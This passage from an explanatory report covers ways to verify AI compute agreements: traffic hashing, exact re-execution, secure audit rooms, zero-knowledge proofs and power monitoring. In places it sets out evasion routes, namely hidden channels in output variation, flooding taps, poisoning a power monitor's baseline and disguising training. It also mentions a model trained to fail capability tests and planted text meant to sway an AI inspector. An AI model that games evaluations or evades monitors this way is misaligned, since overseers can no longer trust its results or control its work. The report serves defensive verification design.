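The defender doesn't have to block every attempt, because exposing one reveals the cheating. A state that wants its rival to keep to the agreement has good reason to avoid being caught, so the model fits such a state well.

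A government that no longer cared about being detected could disconnect the network taps, expel the inspectors and start training with the chips it already has. The verifier would soon notice that the hashes had stopped arriving, but nothing in the system could stop the training. The inequality also fails if a government believes that a short lead would become permanent, because it might finish training before any penalty arrived. Penalties might also not deter an AI system that misbehaved without its owner's knowledge.

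A covert adversary could also build a secret copy of the verification system and practise attacks on it until one worked reliably. Cankaya responds that the attack would still have to defeat every layer of the real system at once, including the guards and the other parties' machines. This makes cheating harder, but the verifier would not know how many attacks the adversary had already tested.

### Can anyone repeat the work exactly?

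Many engineers would doubt step 8, because AI models often give different answers to the same question. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers asked the same model one question 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had switched off the random choice of words.

Rounding causes most of this variation. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips keep more figures, but they add up billions of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests the chip is handling together. A tiny difference can change one word of the AI model's answer, and that word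 affects everything after it.

If honest re-runs of the same work can give different results, a cheat can blame a false record on rounding, hide messages in the differences, or squeeze undeclared work in among the declared requests.

Cankaya argues that the variation looks random only because nobody writes down the conditions. He ran models on rented Nvidia chips with two widely used programs for serving them, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, and didn't change any settings to make the results repeatable. The results matched to the last bit whenever he fixed five things:

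- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the software split the model across chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the chip handled together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The only true source of randomness he found was a type of operation in which parallel parts of the chip add their results to a total in whatever order they finish. It appeared only in certain software for compressed models, and in one case switching to other software removed it.

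Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model, its results exactly matched those from four types of Nvidia chip in the blocks he compared. One test compared 71 million intermediate values. A verifier could therefore check the work without owning the same chips. The rounding errors also show which chip and software produced an answer, and can reveal an undeclared request in the same batch.

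Other work supports this result. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, with every bit correct. Its program is slow, but an auditor needs to repeat each calculation only once. *SFU-Sim* (2026) models the circuits that approximate functions such as exponentials. Cankaya had stored all the circuits' possible outputs in tables of several gigabytes. *SFU-Sim* replaced such tables with a compact model that matched the hardware exactly.

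This is strong evidence for inference, but Cankaya's imitation program covers only a small model of a simple type. He hasn't yet extended it to models that send each token through a few of many specialised parts, as most leading models do, though his repeat tests on real chips included several such models. He tested only Nvidia hardware but expects the same methods to work on other makers' chips, and other researchers have already profiled AMD's in a similar way. A verifier would need the same kind of profile to imitate Huawei's chips.

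Where the conditions can't be recorded so precisely, a verifier could allow for small differences. Karvonen and colleagues have the prover and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The verifier feeds the question and the recorded answer into its own copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have produced the same token at each step. More than 98% of tokens matched. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. After about 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had secretly substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. It was less reliable at detecting subtle changes when the prover and verifier used different types of chip.

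The remaining mismatches leave some room for hidden messages. If either of two tokens would be plausible in 2% of positions, a cheat could hide about one bit in every 50 tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day could then smuggle out roughly 2.5 gigabytes a day. That is about a thousandth of the size of the gradients from one training step of a trillion-weight model. It would be little help to a hidden training run, but it could carry many research notes.

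### Training is harder to repeat

Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Training also runs calculations backwards through the model to work out how the weights should change. Common software for this step adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which can slightly change the result. The chips must then combine their results across the cluster, which adds more variation. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. He cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported very little loss of speed from such software. An earlier version from the American company Thinking Machines slowed inference by about 20%.

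Even with perfectly repeatable software, auditing training would require much more data than auditing customer requests. An auditor can re-run a customer's request with only the question and a model already in the auditing environment. To re-run a training step, the auditor also needs the weights from just before that step and the running averages used to update them. For a very large model, these could take up 10 terabytes or more.

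Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP consists of 100,000 steps. Saving 10 terabytes at every step would take an exabyte of storage, so the developer might save only every hundredth step, which needs 10 petabytes. To check a step just before the next save, auditors would have to start from the previous save and repeat nearly all of the hundred steps. One step takes 10^21 FLOP, or about seven hours on 100 H100s, so a hundred steps take about 29 days. More frequent saves would shorten the audit but require more storage. Shavit's proposed training transcripts have the same trade-off.

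Some critics of Cankaya's draft doubt that developers could work under such rules. A training run depends on the chipmaker's mathematical libraries, the software that connects the chips, automatic tuning, the developer's own code and the system that supplies the data. One unpredictable component is enough to prevent an exact repeat, and any update could introduce one unnoticed. The critics say developers would have to stop updating this software or keep testing it. This would slow honest and forbidden work equally, giving everyone a reason to move serious projects to chips outside the system.

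The experiments largely resolve this objection for inference. A developer can update its software as often as it likes if it records the version and gives the auditing environment a copy. The record has to be exact, because Cankaya found that one major update to Nvidia's libraries changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while a minor one didn't change them. Sharing the copy also reduces secrecy, because it includes any special code that makes the developer's service faster or cheaper than its rivals'.

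The objection is much stronger for training. Nobody has publicly shown an exact audit of a leading training run, and researchers change their training code constantly. An early agreement could avoid the problem by allowing only inference on most monitored chips. Cankaya would probably also start with inference and rely on tests of finished models until training audits are ready.

### The first pilots

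Two organisations are building parts of this system. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks Lucid's equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a much harder test than the cooperative trial visits to drug plants in the 1990s. Amodo Design's account gives no results from either pilot.

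Amodo has published measurements of one component. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, engineers tried to hash everything on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centres. They first had to decide how long each hash should be. With *N* possible hashes, two different packets will by chance share one after about

√(πN/2) packets.

A link full of the smallest packets carries 595 million of them a second. At that rate, 64-bit hashes would produce a repeat after about nine seconds, and 128-bit hashes after some 1,200 years.

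An ordinary server with a 32-core processor kept up with the full link for packets of 1,500 bytes and more. It couldn't keep up with the smallest packets, which suggests that a cheat could flood the link with them to make the server miss some traffic. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The server approach would need one server for every link, and data centres are already moving to links two to four times faster.

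The choice of hash function is another difficulty. The fastest ones in the test use a secret key and aren't designed to resist someone who knows it, but in Cankaya's design the prover would have to know the key to recalculate the hashes. BLAKE3 needs no secret key, but it kept up with the link only when the packets were very large, at 9,000 bytes. Purpose-built circuits might solve both problems, and Amodo plans to try them next.

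The field is still very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first version of the system, in which the prover declares its work and the verifier checks it using added devices and a small, closely guarded cluster. The participants found practically no researchers in China working on verification for an AI treaty. China would need its own experts to examine the taps that record traffic before it could trust them.

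### Plan A and the risk of leaks

The AI Futures Project included a similar system in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published on 9 July 2026 in which governments greatly slow AI development. The plan adds other limits to replay, its term for re-running recorded work. Operators would remove the fast network that connects racks of chips during training and cap the speed of the remaining one. They would also periodically wipe each rack's memory and reload only approved models.

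The wipes are meant to stop training methods that rarely exchange data. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send or receive a complete update for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight. If operators wiped the rack every few hours, it could never build up or pass on such an update. Wiping is still too slow to do that often. In Amodo's first test, a full wipe of a rack took about a day and left some 110 terabytes of drive space untouched. Cankaya expects wiping only the working memory to take tens of minutes, so it might be better to keep drives out of the racks.

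Plan A and Cankaya's design differ most in who controls the machines that repeat the work. A third arrangement would leave this to the prover:

| Who controls the machines | What the verifier can establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier, as in Plan A | Which program and weights produced the output | Code, weights and customers' text, if the machines have a hidden way to send them out |
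| The prover, the verifier and a third party, each with its own cluster, as in Cankaya's design | The same, because the verifier's cluster repeats the work too | The same, if the verifier's cluster gets something past the prover's checks |
| The prover alone | Only that each output follows from its input, and how large the pieces are | Very little |

Critics of Plan A object that the verifier's machines would leak secrets about the prover's methods. Physical isolation might reduce a hidden signal to about a kilobit a second. At that rate, stealing a trillion weights at one byte each would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of notes on a new training method, about 3,000 characters, would take 24 seconds. A limit on the flow of data therefore does very little to protect ideas, though it protects the weights very well. The AI Futures Project accepts that this may be a problem. Its preferred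 version of the plan would have developers share much of this information anyway, which would do little to reassure a government that wanted to keep its companies' methods secret.

If the prover alone repeated the work, the leak would largely disappear, but the verifier could no longer see which program was running. The verifier might still rule out training by limiting the amount of input data for each piece of work. A question of a million tokens is a few megabytes, while a training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data. Splitting the run into small pieces wouldn't help a cheat much, because each piece would need the current weights as input, and those alone would far exceed the limit. The idea looks promising because the verifier would need to know only amounts, as inspectors do under the chemical weapons treaty. But the scheme would still need a device that both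 sides trusted to hash the inputs and outputs, and nobody has tested it against a determined cheat.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists further research that the plan needs. Much of it concerns covert projects, which replay can't find. The team's members had different intuitions about these projects.

### What the taps would miss

Large training runs sometimes use several data centres, as Google's and OpenAI's have done. The links between them carry so much data that recording everything would be very expensive, and a cable hundreds of kilometres long is hard to guard. The verifier could tap both ends and check that hashes of the data leaving one site match hashes of the data arriving at the other. It could also record short stretches of traffic, chosen at random so that the prover couldn't predict them. Cankaya expects the largest new data centres to be big enough that developers won't need to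 split their main training runs. If he is wrong, an agreement might have to forbid split runs or accept weaker checks on them.

Some valuable work produces hardly any traffic. A pod could use 100,000 chip-hours to compare two training methods, and the developer would need only one word to learn which was better. Someone might get that word out through faint radio signals or tiny changes in power use. Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically push these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second but can't eliminate them. Even one kilobit a second is about 10 megabytes a day, or thousands of pages of results. Taps are therefore much better at exposing a hidden training run, which has to move terabytes, than hidden research. Checking how busy the chips were might help, because the declared work would have to account for nearly all of their time.

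Much of the traffic leaving a data centre consists of logins, software updates and control messages, which re-running a model cannot reproduce. Computers also split the same message into packets differently from one transmission to the next. The prover can store these packets instead of regenerating them, but a full 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 4.3 petabytes a day, far more than text conversations take up.

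Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. This assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times what customers' requests alone would produce. Taps on the much faster internal networks would cost more, and operators would probably have to introduce them in stages and record only samples. The auditing clusters, storage and round-the-clock guards would add to the cost. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a total below 10% of the hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has yet built a complete system whose cost could be measured.

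He also asked that *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of the design, stress that the design is only a proposal and that many parts need extensive work. In a later note, Cankaya called his own working paper outdated. He said he had underestimated how soon zero-knowledge proofs might become practical, and that they could replace much of the cumbersome auditing environment. He also saw promise in ways of collecting evidence that would intrude less on a data centre than taps.

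## Limiting what the verifier can learn

The auditing clusters in Cankaya's design need the model's weights, the developer's code and the customers' text to re-run a sample of the developer's work. One of those clusters belongs to the verifier. The verifier has only hashes until an audit begins, but during the audit the prover's secrets are on a machine that a rival built and may have rigged. The prover will therefore want to control everything that leaves the room.

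### The secure evaluation room

Cankaya's auditing environment is an example of a secure evaluation room. The prover's data enters, a program that both sides have approved runs on it, and only a result in a fixed format leaves, such as a sample number and "pass" or "fail". An information barrier similarly limits what inspectors learn about a warhead. The room might need only three racks of servers, so guards can watch it far more closely than a whole data centre. It also needs much stricter protection, because even a very slow hidden signal could leak a company's best ideas to a rival.

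A challenge and its verdict would travel like this:

1. The verifier sends the challenge through an optical fibre that carries light in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but nothing that can detect light, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser.
2. The prover's cluster and the verifier's cluster each run the agreed program on the same data. The program always gives the same result for the same data, so the prover knows exactly what the verifier's cluster ought to send.
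3. The verifier's cluster sends its verdict. A splitter copies the light to the prover, who compares every bit with its own result. An extra or altered bit could be an attempt to smuggle something out.
4. The bits may be correct while the light carries a second message, for example in tiny changes of colour or in the pauses between pulses. The prover's equipment therefore turns the light into an electrical signal, holds it, and sends the same bits again with its own laser, at a time the verifier's cluster can't influence.
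5. The verifier now has to worry that the prover changed a "fail" to a "pass" on the way. Another splitter sends a copy of the new light back to the verifier's cluster, which compares it with the original. If they differ, the cluster can stop answering, and the verifier outside will notice the silence.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers, because the prover relies on its own cluster to detect extra bits and the verifier relies on its own to detect a changed verdict. Both sides need to trust only the fibres, splitters and walls, which either can examine. The clusters should have different components and, as far as possible, different software, or one flaw could compromise both.

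Secrets can also leak through people and broken equipment. A technician who replaces a failed drive could carry off terabytes of data, so any drive that has held the prover's data should probably be destroyed before it leaves the building. The prover could also require inspectors to work in teams with mixed backgrounds and watch one another.

### Matching the machine to the secret

A commercial audit may not need all this. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed audits in which the developer doesn't have to reveal its model or the auditor its test questions, some of which may be classified. A TEE can run such an audit if both sides trust the chipmaker. But according to the workshop report, current TEEs usually can't handle the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

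Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which a treaty must also cover the secret AI work of armies and intelligence agencies. Their scheme combines narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations.

Relying on the chip seems reasonable for a company's test scores or usage statistics, where a leak would cost money. For weights and military records, a government will want a machine that its own experts have checked, and it will also care where that machine is located. Harack and colleagues discuss a neutral site, which would make tampering harder for both sides. However, the prover's data would have to leave the country. A government might allow that for a sample of chatbot records but refuse it for anything an intelligence agency had handled. The most sensitive data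 would probably have to be checked in a room inside the prover's own building.

### Replacing the room with a proof

With a zero-knowledge proof, the prover could do the whole audit on its own machines, without giving the verifier's devices access to the data. But a proof about an AI model has to cover billions of multiplications, whereas the marble example from warhead verification involved two cups.

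*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the three methods that most current systems combine. The prover first commits to the weights. It shows that each input and its output appear together in an agreed table for functions that are awkward to write as arithmetic. It uses sumcheck for the multiplications, which consist of very long sums.

A tiny example shows how sumcheck works. Suppose the prover has four secret numbers, 2, 3, 5 and 10, and claims that they add up to 20. It writes them as the values of a formula at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1, and commits to the formula:

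f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + 4xy

1. The prover adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 5 and 15, and confirms that they make 20.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7, for which 5 + 10x is 75. The prover sends f(7, y), which is 23 + 29y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 23 and 52, and confirms that they make 75.
3. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, for which 23 + 29y is 168. The prover uses the commitment to show that f(7, 5) really is 168.

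A prover that claimed a total of 21 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random x. The prover would then need another false line in step 2, and the check against the commitment in step 3 would expose it. Real systems pick x and y from billions of possible values, so a false total has almost no chance of passing. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a billion numbers take only 30 rounds.

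This simple version checks the sum but doesn't keep the prover's numbers secret. The prover's messages give the verifier three independent equations in four unknowns, and a fourth would reveal all the numbers. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), built for models with about 32 billion weights, leaks information in the same way on a larger scale. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. A true zero-knowledge proof masks the prover's numbers with random ones, which takes some extra work.

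### What the proofs can handle so far

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves a model's inference while hiding its weights, and suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

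Proving only part of the work also saves effort. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided one computation by a 70-billion-weight model into 163 parts, committed to all of them and proved five, three of them chosen at random. A cheat who falsified one part of every request would have about a 2% chance of being caught each time, and about a 98% chance of being caught at least once over 200 requests.

| What the proof covers | Largest model | Cost |
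|---|---|---|
| One token after a stretch of text, by default (FlashProve) | 400 billion weights, 17 billion in use at a time | 72 to 94 times the plain computation, per chip |
| Every token of an answer (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times, without hiding the weights |
| Five of 163 parts of a very short computation (*Seal, Then Sample*) | 70 billion | 21 minutes of proving on ordinary processors |
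| One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model | 13 billion | About 1,000 times |
| One step of full training | 10 million | About 15 minutes |

For inference, the cost is already low enough for random checks. Proving the 3,000 samples that would probably expose a prover with 0.1% false records, at 1,024 tokens each, would take FlashProve

3,000 × 1,024 ÷ 110 ≈ 27,900 seconds,

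or less than eight hours on a single H100.

A bigger difficulty is that the proofs don't yet cover everything a verifier needs. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default setting checks one token per request, an optional setting checks every token less strictly, and neither covers the random choice of words that most chatbots use. Its proofs are also meant for customers, who already know the question and the answer. A foreign verifier shouldn't see either, so the proof would also have to hide both and show that they match the hashes from the network taps.

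Both systems also generate proofs for a modified model that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic is hard to prove. Solberg's whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. On two standard tests, whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals, so customers might not notice the difference. But a developer would have to serve the modified model all the time, or its proofs wouldn't match its recorded traffic.

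Giving up some secrecy makes proofs much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares two methods on a model with 7 billion weights. An older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove one computation. The new method commits to all the intermediate values in under 6 milliseconds, then shows the verifier a random path through them, which includes some of the model's weights. This is fine for a model whose weights are already public, but a rival state could use repeated checks to collect a closed model's weights piece by piece.

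### Proofs of training

Training is far harder to prove. If proving a training run took 1,000 times as long as the run, proving the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s from the earlier example would occupy the same chips for about 80 years. Baker and colleagues estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times, which would extend this to about 40,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a developer doesn't need to prove a whole training run. In their plan, the developer hashes some intermediate results during training, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenges a step, the developer re-runs it in private and proves that randomly chosen numbers from the step match the earlier hashes and follow from one another under the declared procedure. The proof would check the chips' ordinary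 rounded arithmetic, so the developer wouldn't have to train a model that uses only whole numbers. It would also hide the model's design.

The plan estimates that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because the run has to be exactly repeatable. Producing the proofs would cost extra. The plan also estimates that a working demonstration could be ready by about mid-2029, but nobody has built the system yet, and the plan lists 13 open problems. It covers only the initial training of models that use all their weights for every token. Further work would be needed to cover reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, and leading developers rely on both.

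A proof can cover only the finished model and leave out the training run. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose such a proof in *zkLLMPoT*. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations would take 131 seconds by the paper's estimate.

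A proof of a model's test score suits a developer that wants to show how good its model is. Under an agreement that limits capabilities, the developer would rather get a low score. It could commit to a weaker model and hide the strong one, or train the strong one to do badly on tests. In either case, the proof would be valid but would mislead the verifier.

### A leakage budget

No room or proof will be perfectly tight, so the parties have to decide how much leakage they can accept. A model with 10^12 weights of 8 bits each holds 8 × 10^12 bits. Suppose the verifier's cluster can leak one bit by causing a fault on purpose, and the agreement allows 1,000 faults a year before anyone gets suspicious. That is 1,000 bits a year, or about 125 characters of text. Copying the whole model at this rate would take

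8 × 10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 8 billion years.

One bit per fault is too low a figure, however, if the verifier can see which checks failed. In a room that makes a million checks a year, a rigged cluster could choose which 1,000 to spoil, and the pattern itself would be a message. The number of possible patterns is the number of ways to pick 1,000 things from a million, so the message could contain

log₂ C(1,000,000, 1,000) ≈ 11,400 bits.

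The room could instead report only the number of failed checks each month. With at most 1,000 failures a month, each total carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, so a year of reports carries at most about 120 bits. But the verifier would wait up to a month to learn of a problem, and would need another procedure to find out which record caused it.

Even 120 bits can do a lot of damage, because some bits are worth much more than others. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long, so about two years of monthly totals could leak one. A rival that had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could then use the key to read all 8 × 10^12 bits of them. The prover should therefore decrypt its data before bringing it into the room, and keep the keys outside.

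News about a project takes even fewer bits. A single bit can reveal that a large training run has begun, or that it has failed. Six bits can give the week it started, four more can place its size in one of 16 classes, and another can show whether it succeeded. At 11 bits per report, the original budget of 1,000 bits would allow about 90 reports a year. A government that learned its rival's biggest run had just failed might decide it was a good moment to break the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the inspected state fears that the inspector will act on what it learns.

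### What an honest answer reveals

Even if the room never leaks and the program works perfectly, the verifier learns the answers, which can themselves be sensitive. A zero-knowledge proof can't hide them either.

An agreement has to fix the verifier's questions in advance and limit how often anyone can ask them. A verifier that may ask only whether a training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP learns very little from a "no". If it may choose a new threshold each time, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes on a logarithmic scale. Ten honest answers would then narrow a range of 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP down to within about 0.7%. The agreement also has to stop the verifier from learning secrets by subtracting one answer from another. If a country reports its total compute with and without a new site, the difference reveals the size of that site, even if neither total is sensitive by itself.

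Timing is harder to protect. The purpose of requiring notice of large runs is to let the other side know when they start. Reporting them six months later would hide a developer's plans, but the warning would come too late. Reports can also reveal a company's priorities. If a company reports that research took 9% of its compute in one fortnight and 14.9% in the next, the verifier can infer that it has probably started something important. The company could report only that it stayed below a limit of 15%, but the verifier would then have less warning that it was approaching the limit.

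Weights, code, training data and customers' text are much easier to hide, because the answer the verifier needs doesn't include them. The model's design falls in between. Liang and colleagues assume that the auditor knows the design, which a leading developer would probably not accept, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep it private.

For companies this is a fairly good outcome, since most of what a competitor could copy stays secret. Governments have less reason to be satisfied. Baker and colleagues note that leaks that created serious security risks have historically mattered more to the politics of verification than leaks of trade secrets. The scale and timing of a country's largest AI projects are security information, and better cryptography can't hide them from a verifier entitled to ask about them.

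### Who writes the program

Somebody has to turn the agreement into software, which then determines what counts as a pass. If the program is short, experts from both sides can read it, build it separately and confirm that they get the same hash. They can also prove some of its properties mathematically. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, to show that one of its two checking programs accepts only the statements it should. Pogorelec reports that the team still doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A person has to read the Lean definitions to check that they mean what the team intended. Negotiators would have to check a treaty's definition of a training run in the same way.

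If the prover sees the test questions early, it can train a model to handle them, but if it never sees them, one might be a trap. For example, a supposed safety test could fail only those models that recognised the code name of a secret project, and the verdict would then reveal that secret even if the room had no fault. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the test content secret while making the rest of the system transparent, and they discuss how to oversee the verifiers in a separate appendix. The order that Liang and colleagues use would help, because once the prover has committed to its weights, it can safely read the questions and refuse any that look like traps, though a refusal might itself arouse suspicion.

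Some rules need judgement that a short program can't supply, such as whether a job counts as research on capabilities. An AI inspector could read millions of records inside the room. Unlike a human expert, it would take no memories back to a competitor, because the prover can erase it afterwards. The AViD workshop report lists as an open question how to use AI for confidential analysis and share only the combined results.

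An AI inspector is also harder to trust than a short program, because nobody can read a trillion weights the way an expert reads code. The prover can't rule out that the verifier has trained the inspector to react to a particular secret. The verifier also faces the risk that the prover has planted text in the records to persuade the inspector to approve them.

The AI inspector's reports need limits too. If it could explain its verdict in 100 words, with two equally natural options for each word, it could hide 100 bits in the explanation. If it had to pick one of eight standard reasons instead, it could convey only three bits. Each side could also supply its own inspector, and the room would release a verdict only when the two agreed, although models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. The prover would want to study a rival's inspector for weeks before giving it access to any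 data, and would learn a good deal about how to fool it in the process.

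## Power measurements, false alarms and disputes

A power meter is probably the least intrusive check on a data centre. It needs no code, weights or customer data, and an outsider can clamp a sensor around a cable without altering the machine. A chip's current depends on the work it is doing, so a meter can reveal that the chip is doing something its owner didn't declare. But the reading doesn't show what that work is, and many alarms will have innocent causes. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for finding out what happened, and each step can expose more information than the meter did.

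### A test on one chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single Nvidia H200. The alarm needed no examples of forbidden work:

1. Kimpson recorded the chip doing its declared work, which was reading questions, generating answers and sitting idle.
2. A program learned what the current looked like during this work. It scored new recordings by how easily a series of random yes-or-no questions could separate them from the old ones.
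3. Kimpson made further recordings of declared work and set the threshold so that 5% of their five-second windows scored above it.
4. On a separate day, the program scored the latest five seconds of current once every second. An alarm began when three of five consecutive scores passed the threshold.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in which the chip was doing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. The test day also included 188 episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden among ordinary requests. The program detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

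The single false alarm is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare in practice, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for only 28.5 minutes. It also ran a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. A company that serves many models would have to let inspectors record every kind of work it does, and Kimpson didn't test how that effort would grow. The recordings also have to cover several days, because in one check, a program that had learned from a few minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

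Flawed recordings can ruin the method. If inspectors forget to record a declared activity, the monitor flags it as suspicious. When idle time was left out, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, an error that would be easy to notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept training. It then misses hidden training but still raises no alarm during declared work, so it seems to be working well. About 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording was enough to make the monitor miss one of the disguised runs completely.

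Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, and later run known training to confirm that the alarm still works. A corrupted monitor could still pass this test, because the one that missed the disguised run still recognised ordinary training. Warhead inspectors have a similar problem, since their comparison is only as reliable as the reference warhead.

### Other ways to recognise training

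Nvidia's chips already contain counters for power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and used the readings to teach a program to recognise training. Reading the counters doesn't slow the work or reveal its content. But the operator's software reports the readings, so the operator could falsify them, and an agreement would need hardware that prevented this.

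The verifier can avoid that problem by using its own probe. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cables of an H200 chip and recorded its power use while it ran 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly when it updates the model's weights. Disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69%, depending on the model and the method.

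Few data centres would want a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the supply to a whole facility. Chips that train a model together use more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, so the facility's power rises and falls about once a second. Customer requests arrive irregularly and don't produce this steady rhythm.

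| Sensor | Tested on | Training recognised | Permitted work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip, with a program that learned only declared work | One H200 | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | 0.6% of windows while generating answers |
| Probe on one chip, with a program that learned from examples of training | One H200 | 97% of all recordings sorted correctly into training, inference and other work | Counted in the same 97% |
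| Counters inside the chip | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.9% of undisguised and disguised training together | 3.06% |
| One meter for a facility | Simulated power data | At least 96% of five-minute periods, without disguise | 1%, by choice of threshold |

Most of these results get worse when the operator uses a disguise that is new to the program. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, accuracy fell to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp caught between 48 and 88% of cases that used their hardest disguise, and at least 98% after adding a rule that checks for the dip in power. The facility meter caught 87% of the best-hidden runs within a day. In small experiments, an operator using that disguise needed about 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Cheating operators who need nearly twice as many chips are also easier to find by other means.

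The facility meter has worked only on simulated data. It detects a rhythm in power use, which large batches of inference can produce as well as training. Some data centres may also install batteries to even out their load for the electricity grid, which could unintentionally hide the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, varied from about 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, even within one number format. The same amount of energy can therefore support very different amounts of work. In the worst case, a verifier who knew the energy use and the declared format couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in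 that format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format.) In an actual test, the researchers hid 41%.

Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the worst case to 34%. But the verifier would also have to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet confirm independently. With further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's idle power, the figure falls to 5.9%. That is close to the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach with audits, and an error of that size would still be too large for a cap on single training runs. Inspectors can use a power meter to decide when to look closer, but they can't enforce such a cap with it alone.

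### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

One alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If a verifier monitored 100,000 chips separately and each raised alarms at that rate, the total would be

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour,

or about 270,000 a day. If each took an inspector ten minutes, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work at any moment.

The true rate could be very different, since one alarm is too few to estimate it precisely. If alarms are independent, one in 8.8 hours is statistically compatible with anything from one every two weeks to one every 1.6 hours. For 100,000 chips, that is about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour. Kimpson's figures for inference are even less certain. The monitor raised no alarm in 28.5 minutes of inference, but a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour would be consistent with that. All the measurements came from one chip, so nobody knows how much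 the rate varies between chips.

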